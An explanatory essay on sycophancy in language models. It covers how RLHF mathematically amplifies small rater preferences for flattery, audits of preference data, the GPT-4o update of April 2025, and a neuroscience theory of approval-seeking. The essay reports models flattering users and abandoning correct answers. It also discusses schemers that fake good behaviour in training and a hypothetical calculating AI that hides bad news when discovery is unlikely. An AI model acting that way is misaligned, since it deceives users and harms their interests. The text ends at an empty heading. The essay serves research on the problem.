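# Short-sighted flattery and long-term reputation management in AI systems

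## Approval now and esteem later

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear when accuracy or their own interests call for something else. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often praise weak work, go along with mistaken beliefs and drop correct answers when a user objects. A common explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which people compare a model's replies and a second program, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Because people tend to like replies that agree with them, those replies tend to receive high scores.

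Flattery of this kind is aimed only at the next reaction. People also care what others will think of them next year, which leads some to be more candid and others to deceive more patiently. An AI system that could plan ahead and wanted a good reputation for its own sake might do either.

### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophant" comes from ancient Athens, where it joined the Greek words for "fig" and "reveal" and came to mean someone who brought false accusations for personal advantage (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*). The modern dictionary sense kept the self-interested motive, since a sycophant is deliberately insincere to gain favour. AI research has mostly dropped the motive. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, without assumptions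 about intent, because experimenters can seldom observe it. This is sensible for measurement, but it leaves out the intent that separates a flatterer who wants approval today from one who is building a reputation.

Suppose a founder brings a business plan to the same adviser every month. The plan is flawed because it counts on customers whom nobody has asked. The founder is proud of it and hopes to hear that it is ready, so the adviser must choose between praise and candour. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for deciding when such praise is sycophantic. First, the founder must have given some cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-image. Second, the adviser must move toward that cue. Third, the move must compromise accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. To check the third condition, the researchers ask whether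 a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different.

Warmth is not flattery by this test. An adviser can admire the work that went into the plan without flattering anyone, provided they then ask about the customers. If they stop at the admiration, they have flattered, even if every word was true. The test's weakness is that someone has to know what the honest adviser would have said, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for business plans.

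Ye and colleagues sort the behaviours themselves. Flattery can concern the user's position (claims, opinions, values) or the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings), and it can be open or subtle, working through framing, omission or tone. "Your sales forecast is right" is open flattery of a position, and choosing only the evidence that favours the forecast is the subtle version. "You are a born entrepreneur" is open flattery of a person; quietly holding the plan to a lower standard does the same job without a compliment. The review counted how many papers covered each kind, and a paper could count more than once:

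| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: traits and abilities | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Subtle | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Researchers know most about models that give in to users on factual questions and very little about models that lower their standards, which is probably the more common fault in a kind adviser.

The same team asked 106 researchers with relevant publications to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is its main cause. However, they disagreed on what counts as sycophancy, with agreement between individual experts at 0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average over all 106 still gave a stable ranking. Giving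 up a correct answer under pushback scored highest, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, and leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored 0.39, barely above neutral.

That low figure fits a wider pattern. Open and subtle flattery of positions scored about the same (1.13 and 1.20), while flattery of persons scored 1.15 when open and 0.14 when subtle. The sample was mostly academic and mostly American, and the pattern lost statistical significance when the team counted every negative rating as neutral, so the exact gap deserves little weight. The pattern is still relevant to the founder's case, because an adviser who never brings up the missing customers fails Li and colleagues' test outright, yet many experts would hesitate to call that adviser a sycophant.

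Similar disagreements appear in benchmark results. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. Both rankings can be right because the benchmarks measure different things.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with equal sycophancy scores may fail for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict, and that a fix for one need not work on the other. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes "substantive" sycophancy, in which the model's judgment shifts toward the user's, from "social" sycophancy, such as excessive praise, which need not involve any change of judgment. An adviser who calls a plan wonderful while thinking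 it hopeless still knows the truth, and could tell it when honesty was to the adviser's advantage.

### Approval, esteem and reputation

Approval here means a person's favourable reaction to one reply or act at the time, such as a smile, a thank-you or a click on the thumbs-up. Esteem is a good opinion that lasts beyond any single exchange. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit have written most about esteem. In the simplest case that Brennan and Pettit (2004) describe, an observer sees an actor do something or show some disposition, and immediately and involuntarily forms an attitude for or against.

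Esteem is an attitude, not an act such as applause. Duke Chronicle's *Brennan talks of esteem, not money* (2003) reports a talk in which Brennan said that 40% of people washed their hands in an empty restroom and 80% did so when somebody else was there. People wash because they don't want others to think them dirty, even though nobody will applaud them for it. Nobody can sell such an opinion, because it forms by itself. In *The Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit call esteem an untradable commodity that depends on people's performance, publicity and presentation relative to others.

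This is why approval and esteem can differ. A founder can click the thumbs-up out of politeness but cannot choose to believe that the adviser's judgment is sound. The founder may leave a meeting annoyed and respect the adviser more for it a year later. Or the founder may leave delighted, find that the customers never come, and think less of the adviser who said the plan was ready.

Esteem depends on what the observer sees, so a good performer can win it without deserving it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith wrote that people naturally desire "not only praise, but praiseworthiness", meaning that they want to be the proper object of praise even if nobody ever gives it. An adviser who wants esteem has a reason to be candid about flaws that the founder will one day discover, but only an adviser who wants to deserve esteem has the same reason to be candid about flaws that will stay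 hidden.

Reputation is more practical than approval or esteem. It is what others believe about an agent's honesty, ability or goodwill, and they use it to decide how to treat the agent. The founder uses the adviser's reputation to decide whether to come back next month or take a warning seriously. Someone can want esteem for its own sake without wanting a reputation, or build a reputation only for the fees it brings.

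### Reward, episodes and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The system need not want the reward. Joe Carlsmith, whose *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models might fake good behaviour during training, stresses that the algorithm does not settle what aims, if any, the model develops. Similarly, a child whose parents praise tidiness may grow up wanting praise, order, or neither.

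An episode is the stretch of activity, such as a reply, a conversation or a task, whose rewards the training algorithm adds up when it updates the model. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines it as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, and notes that this set may not match a transcript. If a model does some work and then gets a separate reward for checking it, the work and the check belong to different episodes, even if they appear in the same transcript.

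Within an episode, later rewards may count for less. The usual sum, the return at time *t*, is

G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next step counts compared with this one. At γ = 0.9 a reward one step away keeps nine-tenths of its weight and a reward ten steps away keeps about a third. At γ = 0 only the present step counts, and training of that sort is myopic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, class ordinary sycophancy as a single-step fault. A reply that matches the user's beliefs collects its reward straight away, so a model can learn to flatter without learning to plan.

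### Three kinds of horizon

Calling a system "short-sighted" or "far-sighted" is ambiguous because the term can refer to its training, its goals or its skill at planning. Any one of these can have a long time horizon without the others having one.

The *training horizon* is how far into the future an action's consequences can lie and still affect how training rewards or punishes it. Carlsmith's test is to find the period after an action that training actively punishes the model for neglecting. If training runs from January to July, nothing that happens in August can have shaped the result. For chatbots, the horizon is often far shorter than the training run. The position paper *Position* (2026) explains that this happens because effects on people's well-being arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training uses plentiful signals instead, and reward given turn by turn favours staying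 agreeable.

Calling a period an "episode" does not guarantee that training will optimize only for reward within it. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day labelled an episode. In experiments on similar games by Krueger and others, a basic policy-gradient algorithm learned to take the point, as the label would suggest. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes learned to give the points away, even though it was supposed to ignore reward from later episodes.

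The *goal horizon* is how far into the future the trained system itself cares about outcomes. Carlsmith imagines a model that learns to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It might end up wanting coins in the next ten minutes or coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward in training. As a precedent, he notes that evolution has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who worry about the next trillion. The analogy shows that a process can produce goals that extend further in time than the process itself has run, but not how often this happens.

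A system can also care about a shorter period than its training episodes cover. *Fitness-Seekers* describes one that cares only about the return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, this system behaves in training exactly like one that cares about the whole episode. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concludes more generally that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on the motive. Researchers still disagree about which motives training tends to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several candidates that can all produce high-scoring behaviour, including a desire for reward itself, a bundle of habits tied to particular contexts, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

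*Planning ability* is the capacity to work out now what later steps will need. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured a small version of it by testing how much information about later words a model's computation held before the model wrote anything. On strings from an artificial grammar, that information faded within a few words. On puzzles that asked for a path through a network, it held steady or grew for the later steps. The training objectives were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the task. The paths had at most four intermediate points, whereas managing a founder's opinion would require planning over years. Next-word prediction is also somewhat less short-sighted than it sounds because, as Carlsmith notes, language models in training also benefit from computation that helps with later words.

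How far ahead an adviser can foresee, how far ahead they care about, and the period over which their work is judged can vary independently. One adviser may foresee that a client's plan will collapse in a year and not mind, because they care only about having a pleasant afternoon. Another may want lifelong respect but fail to see that today's compliment will lose it. A firm might pay its advisers by how their clients fare after five years and still end up with people who just enjoy agreeable meetings, if such meetings happened to coincide with good results while the advisers were forming their habits.

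An AI system's foresight can even come from an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues propose rewarding each step immediately and including in that reward an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The training horizon is only one step long, but the resulting behaviour can still serve long-term goals, to the extent that the overseer can foresee them.

### Three advisers

There are three versions of the adviser to compare. All can see the flaw in the founder's plan, and none cares about the founder's company for its own sake.

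The *short-sighted adviser* cares only about making the current meeting with a founder go well. The adviser offers praise or hard questions, whichever the founder is in the mood for, and ignores last month's promises and next year's regrets. The adviser may be very good at judging what will please the founder in the next hour, and may even know that the praise will look foolish by spring.

The *human-like adviser* wants to be thought well of, a desire of the sort that the researcher Steven Byrnes calls Approval Reward. This is a proposed innate reward that fires when someone who matters to us seems to think well of us, or when we merely imagine that they do. The reward is immediate, but it can respond to the imagined approval of a colleague who is not in the room or a founder looking back years later. Such an adviser may dislike both giving bad news and the thought of being a flatterer, and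 it is hard to say in advance which feeling will be stronger.

The *calculating adviser* wants the highest possible esteem over years, doesn't care about immediate approval, and uses both praise and candour to reach that goal. This adviser gives bad news when the founder is likely to find out anyway and remember who gave the warning, and hides it when discovery is unlikely. The choice also depends on how long the relationship will last.

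These descriptions concern goals and planning and do not specify the training horizon. A model that resembled the calculating adviser might have been trained on single replies or on year-long projects. One meeting would also not reveal which adviser the founder had hired, because all three praise a sound plan, as an honest adviser would.

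## How training on single replies produces flattery

RLHF determines only which replies become more common, not which of the three advisers a model should resemble. It can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

### From comparisons to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual training method. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and teach it to imitate good answers to instructions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then show raters a prompt with two replies and ask which is better. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for these comparisons when it trained InstructGPT, whose methods it later used for ChatGPT.

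Suppose the prompt is the founder's business plan. One reply calls it ready and the other asks who the customers are. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and developers fit the scores so that they predict the raters' choices. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Only the difference between the scores matters. If raters pick the praise 62 times in 100, its score ends up about 0.5 higher.

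In the last step the model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, π is the model in training (the "policy"), and π₀ is the model at the start of this step. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of replies under π have moved from those under π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the model would drift toward strange text that happens to score well.

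Nothing in this formula stands for the next conversation. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so a reply has no influence on which prompt follows, and Lambert notes that one prompt and one reply make up the complete episode. Implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1. In a long task that would be extreme patience, but here there is no later step for it to apply to. The founder may come back furious in the spring, and no term changes. (Some newer methods do reward whole conversations.)

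The rating of a reply can reflect earlier turns, because the prompt may include them. It can reflect later consequences only if the rater anticipates them, for instance by picturing the failed launch and marking the praise down. The Google DeepMind proposal described earlier also relies on an overseer's foresight, but ordinary RLHF doesn't ask the rater to look ahead.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

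The best policy for this objective has a simple form. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can bring no gain. So r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must have the same value for every reply, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

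where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the starting model praises the founder's plan 20% of the time and asks about customers the other 80%, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Raters prefer the praise only 62% of the time, which corresponds to 0.5 more reward for flattery. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.5/0.25</sup> = e², or about 7.4. The odds rise to about 1.85, so the trained model praises the plan about 65% of the time.

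The divergence penalty stops the share at 65%. Going all the way to 100% would add 0.40 to the expected reward and 0.40 to the penalty, for no net gain. With a smaller β, the share would stop at a higher level.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove two theorems about this tilt. (They use β for the inverse of the β used here.) Let g be 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for any other. Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the share of flattery on a prompt:

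new share − old share = Cov(g, e<sup>r/β</sup>) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own replies, so flattery grows exactly when flattering replies have a higher average exponential weight than the others. In the founder's case the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1) = 1.02 and Z is 2.28, which gives the same rise of 45 points.

Theorem 2 replaces the exponential weight with the reward itself. Flattery rises under any sufficiently gentle tuning if the covariance between g and r, averaged over prompts, is positive. On a single prompt, positive covariance means that flattering replies have a higher average reward than non-flattering ones.

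This result depends on the tuning being gentle. Suppose every candid reply scores 1, while 95% of flattering replies score 0.5 and the other 5% score 3, perhaps because they contain an especially charming phrase. Flattery then averages 0.625, well below candour. With gentle tuning (β = 10), flattery falls from 20% of replies to 19.4%. With stronger tuning (β = 0.25), the few charming replies dominate and flattery rises to 97%, which an audit of average rewards would not have predicted.

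Training does not always amplify flattery much. If the reward favours correction, the same algebra implies that training reduces flattery. If the starting model almost never flatters on a question, flattery stays rare. With the founder's numbers, a share of 0.1% rises to only 0.7%. The theorems also describe an ideal optimum with an exact reward model, which real training only approximates.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the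 number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops the growth: subtracting a penalty from replies that agree with a false belief. In the founder's case the penalty is 0.5, the size of the gap. Someone must still detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false, the same difficulty that arises with business plans.

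### What raters prefer

Preference tuning became the standard explanation for sycophancy with Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Later audits also find that preference data favors flattery, but only slightly. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied social flattery in advice, where there is often no fact to check. Across 1,445 advice questions from three preference datasets, 38% of preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Indirect replies, which give vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, made up 58% of preferred replies and 54% of rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from a fourth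 dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, validation was rare (5% of preferred replies and 4% of rejected ones), while indirectness was more common (47% and 41%). In both samples, preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

The exponential can enlarge even a small gap of five points. If the two replies in each pair were independent, 38% against 33% would mean that a validating reply beats a non-validating one about 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 0.22. That difference would multiply the odds of validation by 2.4 at β = 0.25 and by about nine at β = 0.1.

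Models' tendency to accept the user's framing is harder to explain this way. On open-ended advice questions, the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested validated users in 72% of replies, compared with 22% of human answers, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. Raters showed no preference for replies that accepted the user's framing, so the 28-point difference probably has another cause.

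A rater who rewards agreement may be rewarding accuracy, because the user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference for agreement involved valid claims. For valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

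On invalid claims about morals and personal conflicts, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits their conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways and nobody has trained matched models to test it.

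Using an AI as the judge doesn't automatically help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. They then trained a small Llama model against rubrics for 20 values they expected to cause trouble. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rubric emphasized the value and 36.9% when it emphasized the opposite. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the risk comes from how particular rubrics define kindness.

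### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

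OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a new signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

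The tilt depends on the sum of the signals. If the main signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.6 and the clicks raise it by 0.3, the net effect is a penalty of 0.3. Halving the main signal's weight and doubling that of the clicks turns this into a gain of 0.3, even if no rater changes their mind. The clicks also come from the person who wrote the prompt, which is the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect.

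The checks before release shared a weakness with the training, since both relied partly on users' approval. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before deployment measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI describes its fuller account as an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. GPT-4o was also flattering users before the update. Cheng and colleagues found that a release from November 2024, months earlier, validated people seeking advice 56 percentage points more often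 than human answers did.

### How much flattery comes before preference tuning

If raters' preferences were the main source of sycophancy, models should be fairly candid until preference tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives each model's sycophancy score, in percent, for the base model, after SFT and after preference tuning.

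| Model | Gives up correct answers (SycEval) | Echoes the user's opinions (Perez) | Social flattery (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Scores after SFT were already at least 92% of those after preference tuning. Social flattery rose most during SFT, except for acceptance of the user's framing, which was already high in the base models. This fits the finding that raters don't reward it.

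SFT comes before preference tuning in each of these pipelines, but much of its data came from larger models that had already been through preference tuning. A small model that learns to flatter by copying their answers has indirectly learned the preferences of the larger models' raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence, because the makers of the larger models have not published how they trained them. Their results show that fixing only the last stage of a small model's training would leave most of its flattery in place, but they don't rule out human preferences as the original cause.

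Yao, Parihar and colleagues (October 2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours with different origins. They gave 13 checkpoints from five model lineages multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability of each answer letter. Every base model already shifted toward the answer the user suggested. Post-training (everything after the base model) mostly made models surer of their own answers, multiplying the lead of their favourite answer by two to twenty. A surer model changes its answer less often even if the user's remark carries as much weight as before, so a low rate of changed answers can hide the same deference.

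When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every model after SFT or later training gave up correct answers more often than its base did, at every level of certainty. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT checkpoint did this most, and preference tuning reduced it. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. When the user's second message named a wrong answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

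The base models in Yang and colleagues' table seem to contradict this, since they gave up correct answers very often. But SycEval's rebuttals escalate to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' challenge included no reason. Base models also produce a lot of garbled text in conversation, so any score for them is unreliable.

The best evidence that preference tuning contributes to sycophancy comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They found that OLMo 3 caved to pushback 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32% of the time after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 percentage points from preference tuning in the same model, but on their test it was already caving about 60% of the time. Blank and colleagues used short factual questions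 and brief challenges, which left more room for an increase.

A preference for agreement in the training data was not the cause. OLMo 3 learned from pairs of replies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. In half the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the "chosen" reply, which was treated as better, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the "rejected" reply. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. By the standards of Cheng's or Bhattacharjee's audits, this dataset does not appear to favor agreement.

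However, the large model caved to pushback 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and DPO trains a model to write more like the model behind the preferred replies and less like the one behind the rejected replies. Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels. The trained model caved 35% of the time when the large model's replies were labeled as better, and 0.6% of the time when the tiny model's were. When they trained the model only to imitate the chosen replies from OLMo 3's full preference dataset, caving rose less than half as much as it had under DPO. Tülu 3, whose developers drew replies from a wider pool of models, caved slightly less after preference tuning, but its rate more than doubled when the researchers rebuilt its data with the same two Qwen models.

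Preference tuning can therefore add flattery even when no human or AI rater rewarded it. The amount depends on how the model is trained and on the kind of flattery. Most of these experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Flattery copied from people

Some flattery may come from human writing, because people write with their reputations in mind. A reviewer softens a verdict because they will share an office with the author next year. A consultant puts a warning in an email so that no client can later say they kept quiet. A model that learns to predict such text can pick up both habits without having the lasting work relationships that give people reasons for them.

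Base models absorb some social knowledge. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, a professor's claim influenced them more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers picked ten such comparisons and checked them in each lineage on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the difference ran in the same direction in the base model and its finished descendant. But some of what looks like deference is a cruder effect, in which seeing the letter B makes a model more likely to answer B, whoever mentions it. A sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

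Human text also contains plenty of candour, for various reasons. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a friend who gives advice has to live with its effects on everyone involved, which discourages easy validation. Yet many of the blunt human answers in their benchmark are top-voted comments on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Those commenters will probably never meet the person they are scolding, and if they want approval, they want it from the other readers, who vote on the comments. A model that learns bluntness from them could still be learning to please an audience.

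This matters for the tilt because the formula depends on the starting probability π₀ as well as on reward. If developers removed all bias from the raters, so that praise and candour earned the founder's adviser equal reward, flattery would return to its starting share of 20%, not to zero. To reduce it to about 3%, they would have to score flattery 0.5 lower than candour or change the text that the model imitated earlier.

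The same holds for candour that sounds far-sighted. A base model may sometimes produce a reply like "better to hear this from me now than from your investors in the spring", because people write such things. If raters like it as much as the alternatives, training on single replies doesn't change how often the model produces it. The model would then sound like an adviser protecting a long relationship, although no stage of its training took into account what happened after the reply.

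## How an innate desire for approval would work

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute who works mainly on the brain. He traces the motives people usually have for writing things like "better to hear this from me now" to Approval Reward, the innate desire that drives the human-like adviser. He has also proposed how the brain might produce this desire and how it could sustain plans that take years.

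### What triggers the reward

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with two parts. A learning system, which includes the cortex and striatum, learns every concept from experience. A steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes from the genes and supplies the rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

This division creates a puzzle about praise. No gene can contain the concept "my colleague thinks my advice was sound", because the brain builds that concept during life and stores it in a form that the steering system cannot read. Yet hearing of the colleague's opinion feels good. Suppose the colleague is called Zoe. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves the problem in four steps:

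1. Innate detectors react to a face, a voice or eye contact, and switch on a signal that amounts to "I am thinking about a person".
2. For a fraction of a second, that signal draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore the one Zoe seems to have.
3. Other circuits have already learned, from one's own pleasure and displeasure, how the cortex represents those feelings. They now respond to Zoe's in the same way and pass the result to the steering system.
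4. The steering system turns the result into reward. Zoe's pleasure feels good if the brain classes her as a friend and bad if it classes her as an enemy, and the effect is larger when the encounter feels important.

So far this explains only why people like their friends to be happy. The desire for approval comes from the timing of the circuit's response. It responds most strongly when Zoe makes eye contact, turns around or says "hey", and at those moments she is nearly always thinking about the person she is looking at. That person's brain therefore learns to seek situations in which Zoe is pleased while thinking about them, and it needs no separate detector for admiration.

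The fourth step also explains why some people's opinions count more than others'. Byrnes first thought that people want approval from others in proportion to how much they admire them. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake, which the body registers as a jolt of alertness. A boss's smile therefore has a bigger effect than that of an equally likeable neighbour. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but when he met the few famous people he admires, he felt an unusually strong urge to please them. If the founder with the flawed business plan were famous, the adviser would find it harder to mention the missing customers.

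Nobody has found the cells that would produce an innate desire for approval. Byrnes suspects they are small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region researchers have barely studied in humans. He is confident about the division into two systems but less confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He describes his accounts of particular social instincts as "oversimplified at best". A preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still aims only "to sketch an answer". Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses the two-system picture, but that picture could be right even if Approval Reward does not exist.

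### Imagined audiences

Someone who fears spiders gets nervous when told there is one behind them, before seeing anything. The brain has learned to link the idea of a spider to the innate reaction, so the idea is enough to set it off. Byrnes thinks that approval works the same way. Picturing Zoe's reaction produces a faint echo of the reward that her real reaction would bring, and people can picture it whenever they like. Nobody has counted, but he guesses that a typical person does so constantly, as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

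One of his examples is his habit of rereading a blog post after someone important to him has complimented it. He eventually realized that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

The imagined reaction need not be accurate. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs him to watch while he beats the last opponent in a video game. Byrnes watches, telling the boy both before and after that he doesn't care, and the boy beams and thanks him. Byrnes explains that people by default assume others feel what they would feel themselves, and the boy would be thrilled in Byrnes's place. In the same way, an adviser who loves compliments could praise a founder and enjoy imagining the founder's gratitude, even if the founder finds the praise useless.

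### Credit, status, norms and pride

Byrnes traces several habits to Approval Reward. Because people feel good about those who help them and bad about those who harm them, the reward makes credit attractive and blame painful. This can produce a sincere desire to help, but also sugar-coating, feigned ignorance of problems, lies and sycophancy. Approval Reward also leads people to seek status, at least the kind based on admiration rather than fear, because being around people who are glad to see us is pleasant.

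People come to follow norms by doing what their friends and the people they admire would like to see. They are selective about whom they try to please. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately offend, forty-year-olds. People also punish those who break a norm, because this shows their friends which side they are on. One reader objected that such punishment could never have started, because attacking a liar earns no approval until people know that it is a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes responded by adding an earlier stage, in which people get angry at anyone who makes their lives worse, as when one sister wants pizza and the other campaigns for sushi. Everyone learns from this that anger at something means dislike of it, and can then use anger to display their values.

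Pride is the habit that matters most for honesty. Thinking about oneself, unlike thinking about a sore knee, usually involves some sense of how one looks to others, so it feels good when friends would admire what they saw. Byrnes argues that this is why people treat admirable desires as their own and other desires as intrusions. For example, someone whose friends admire reading will blame restlessness when they go for a walk instead. If those friends admired solitary walks, the same person would stay in with a novel and complain of being addicted to it.

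This mechanism does not favour candour, because what the adviser feels ashamed of depends on what the firm values. If the partners admire bluntness, the adviser will experience flattery as a lapse, but if the firm prides itself on happy clients, the same adviser will feel ashamed of having upset the founder.

### An immediate reward for a long plan

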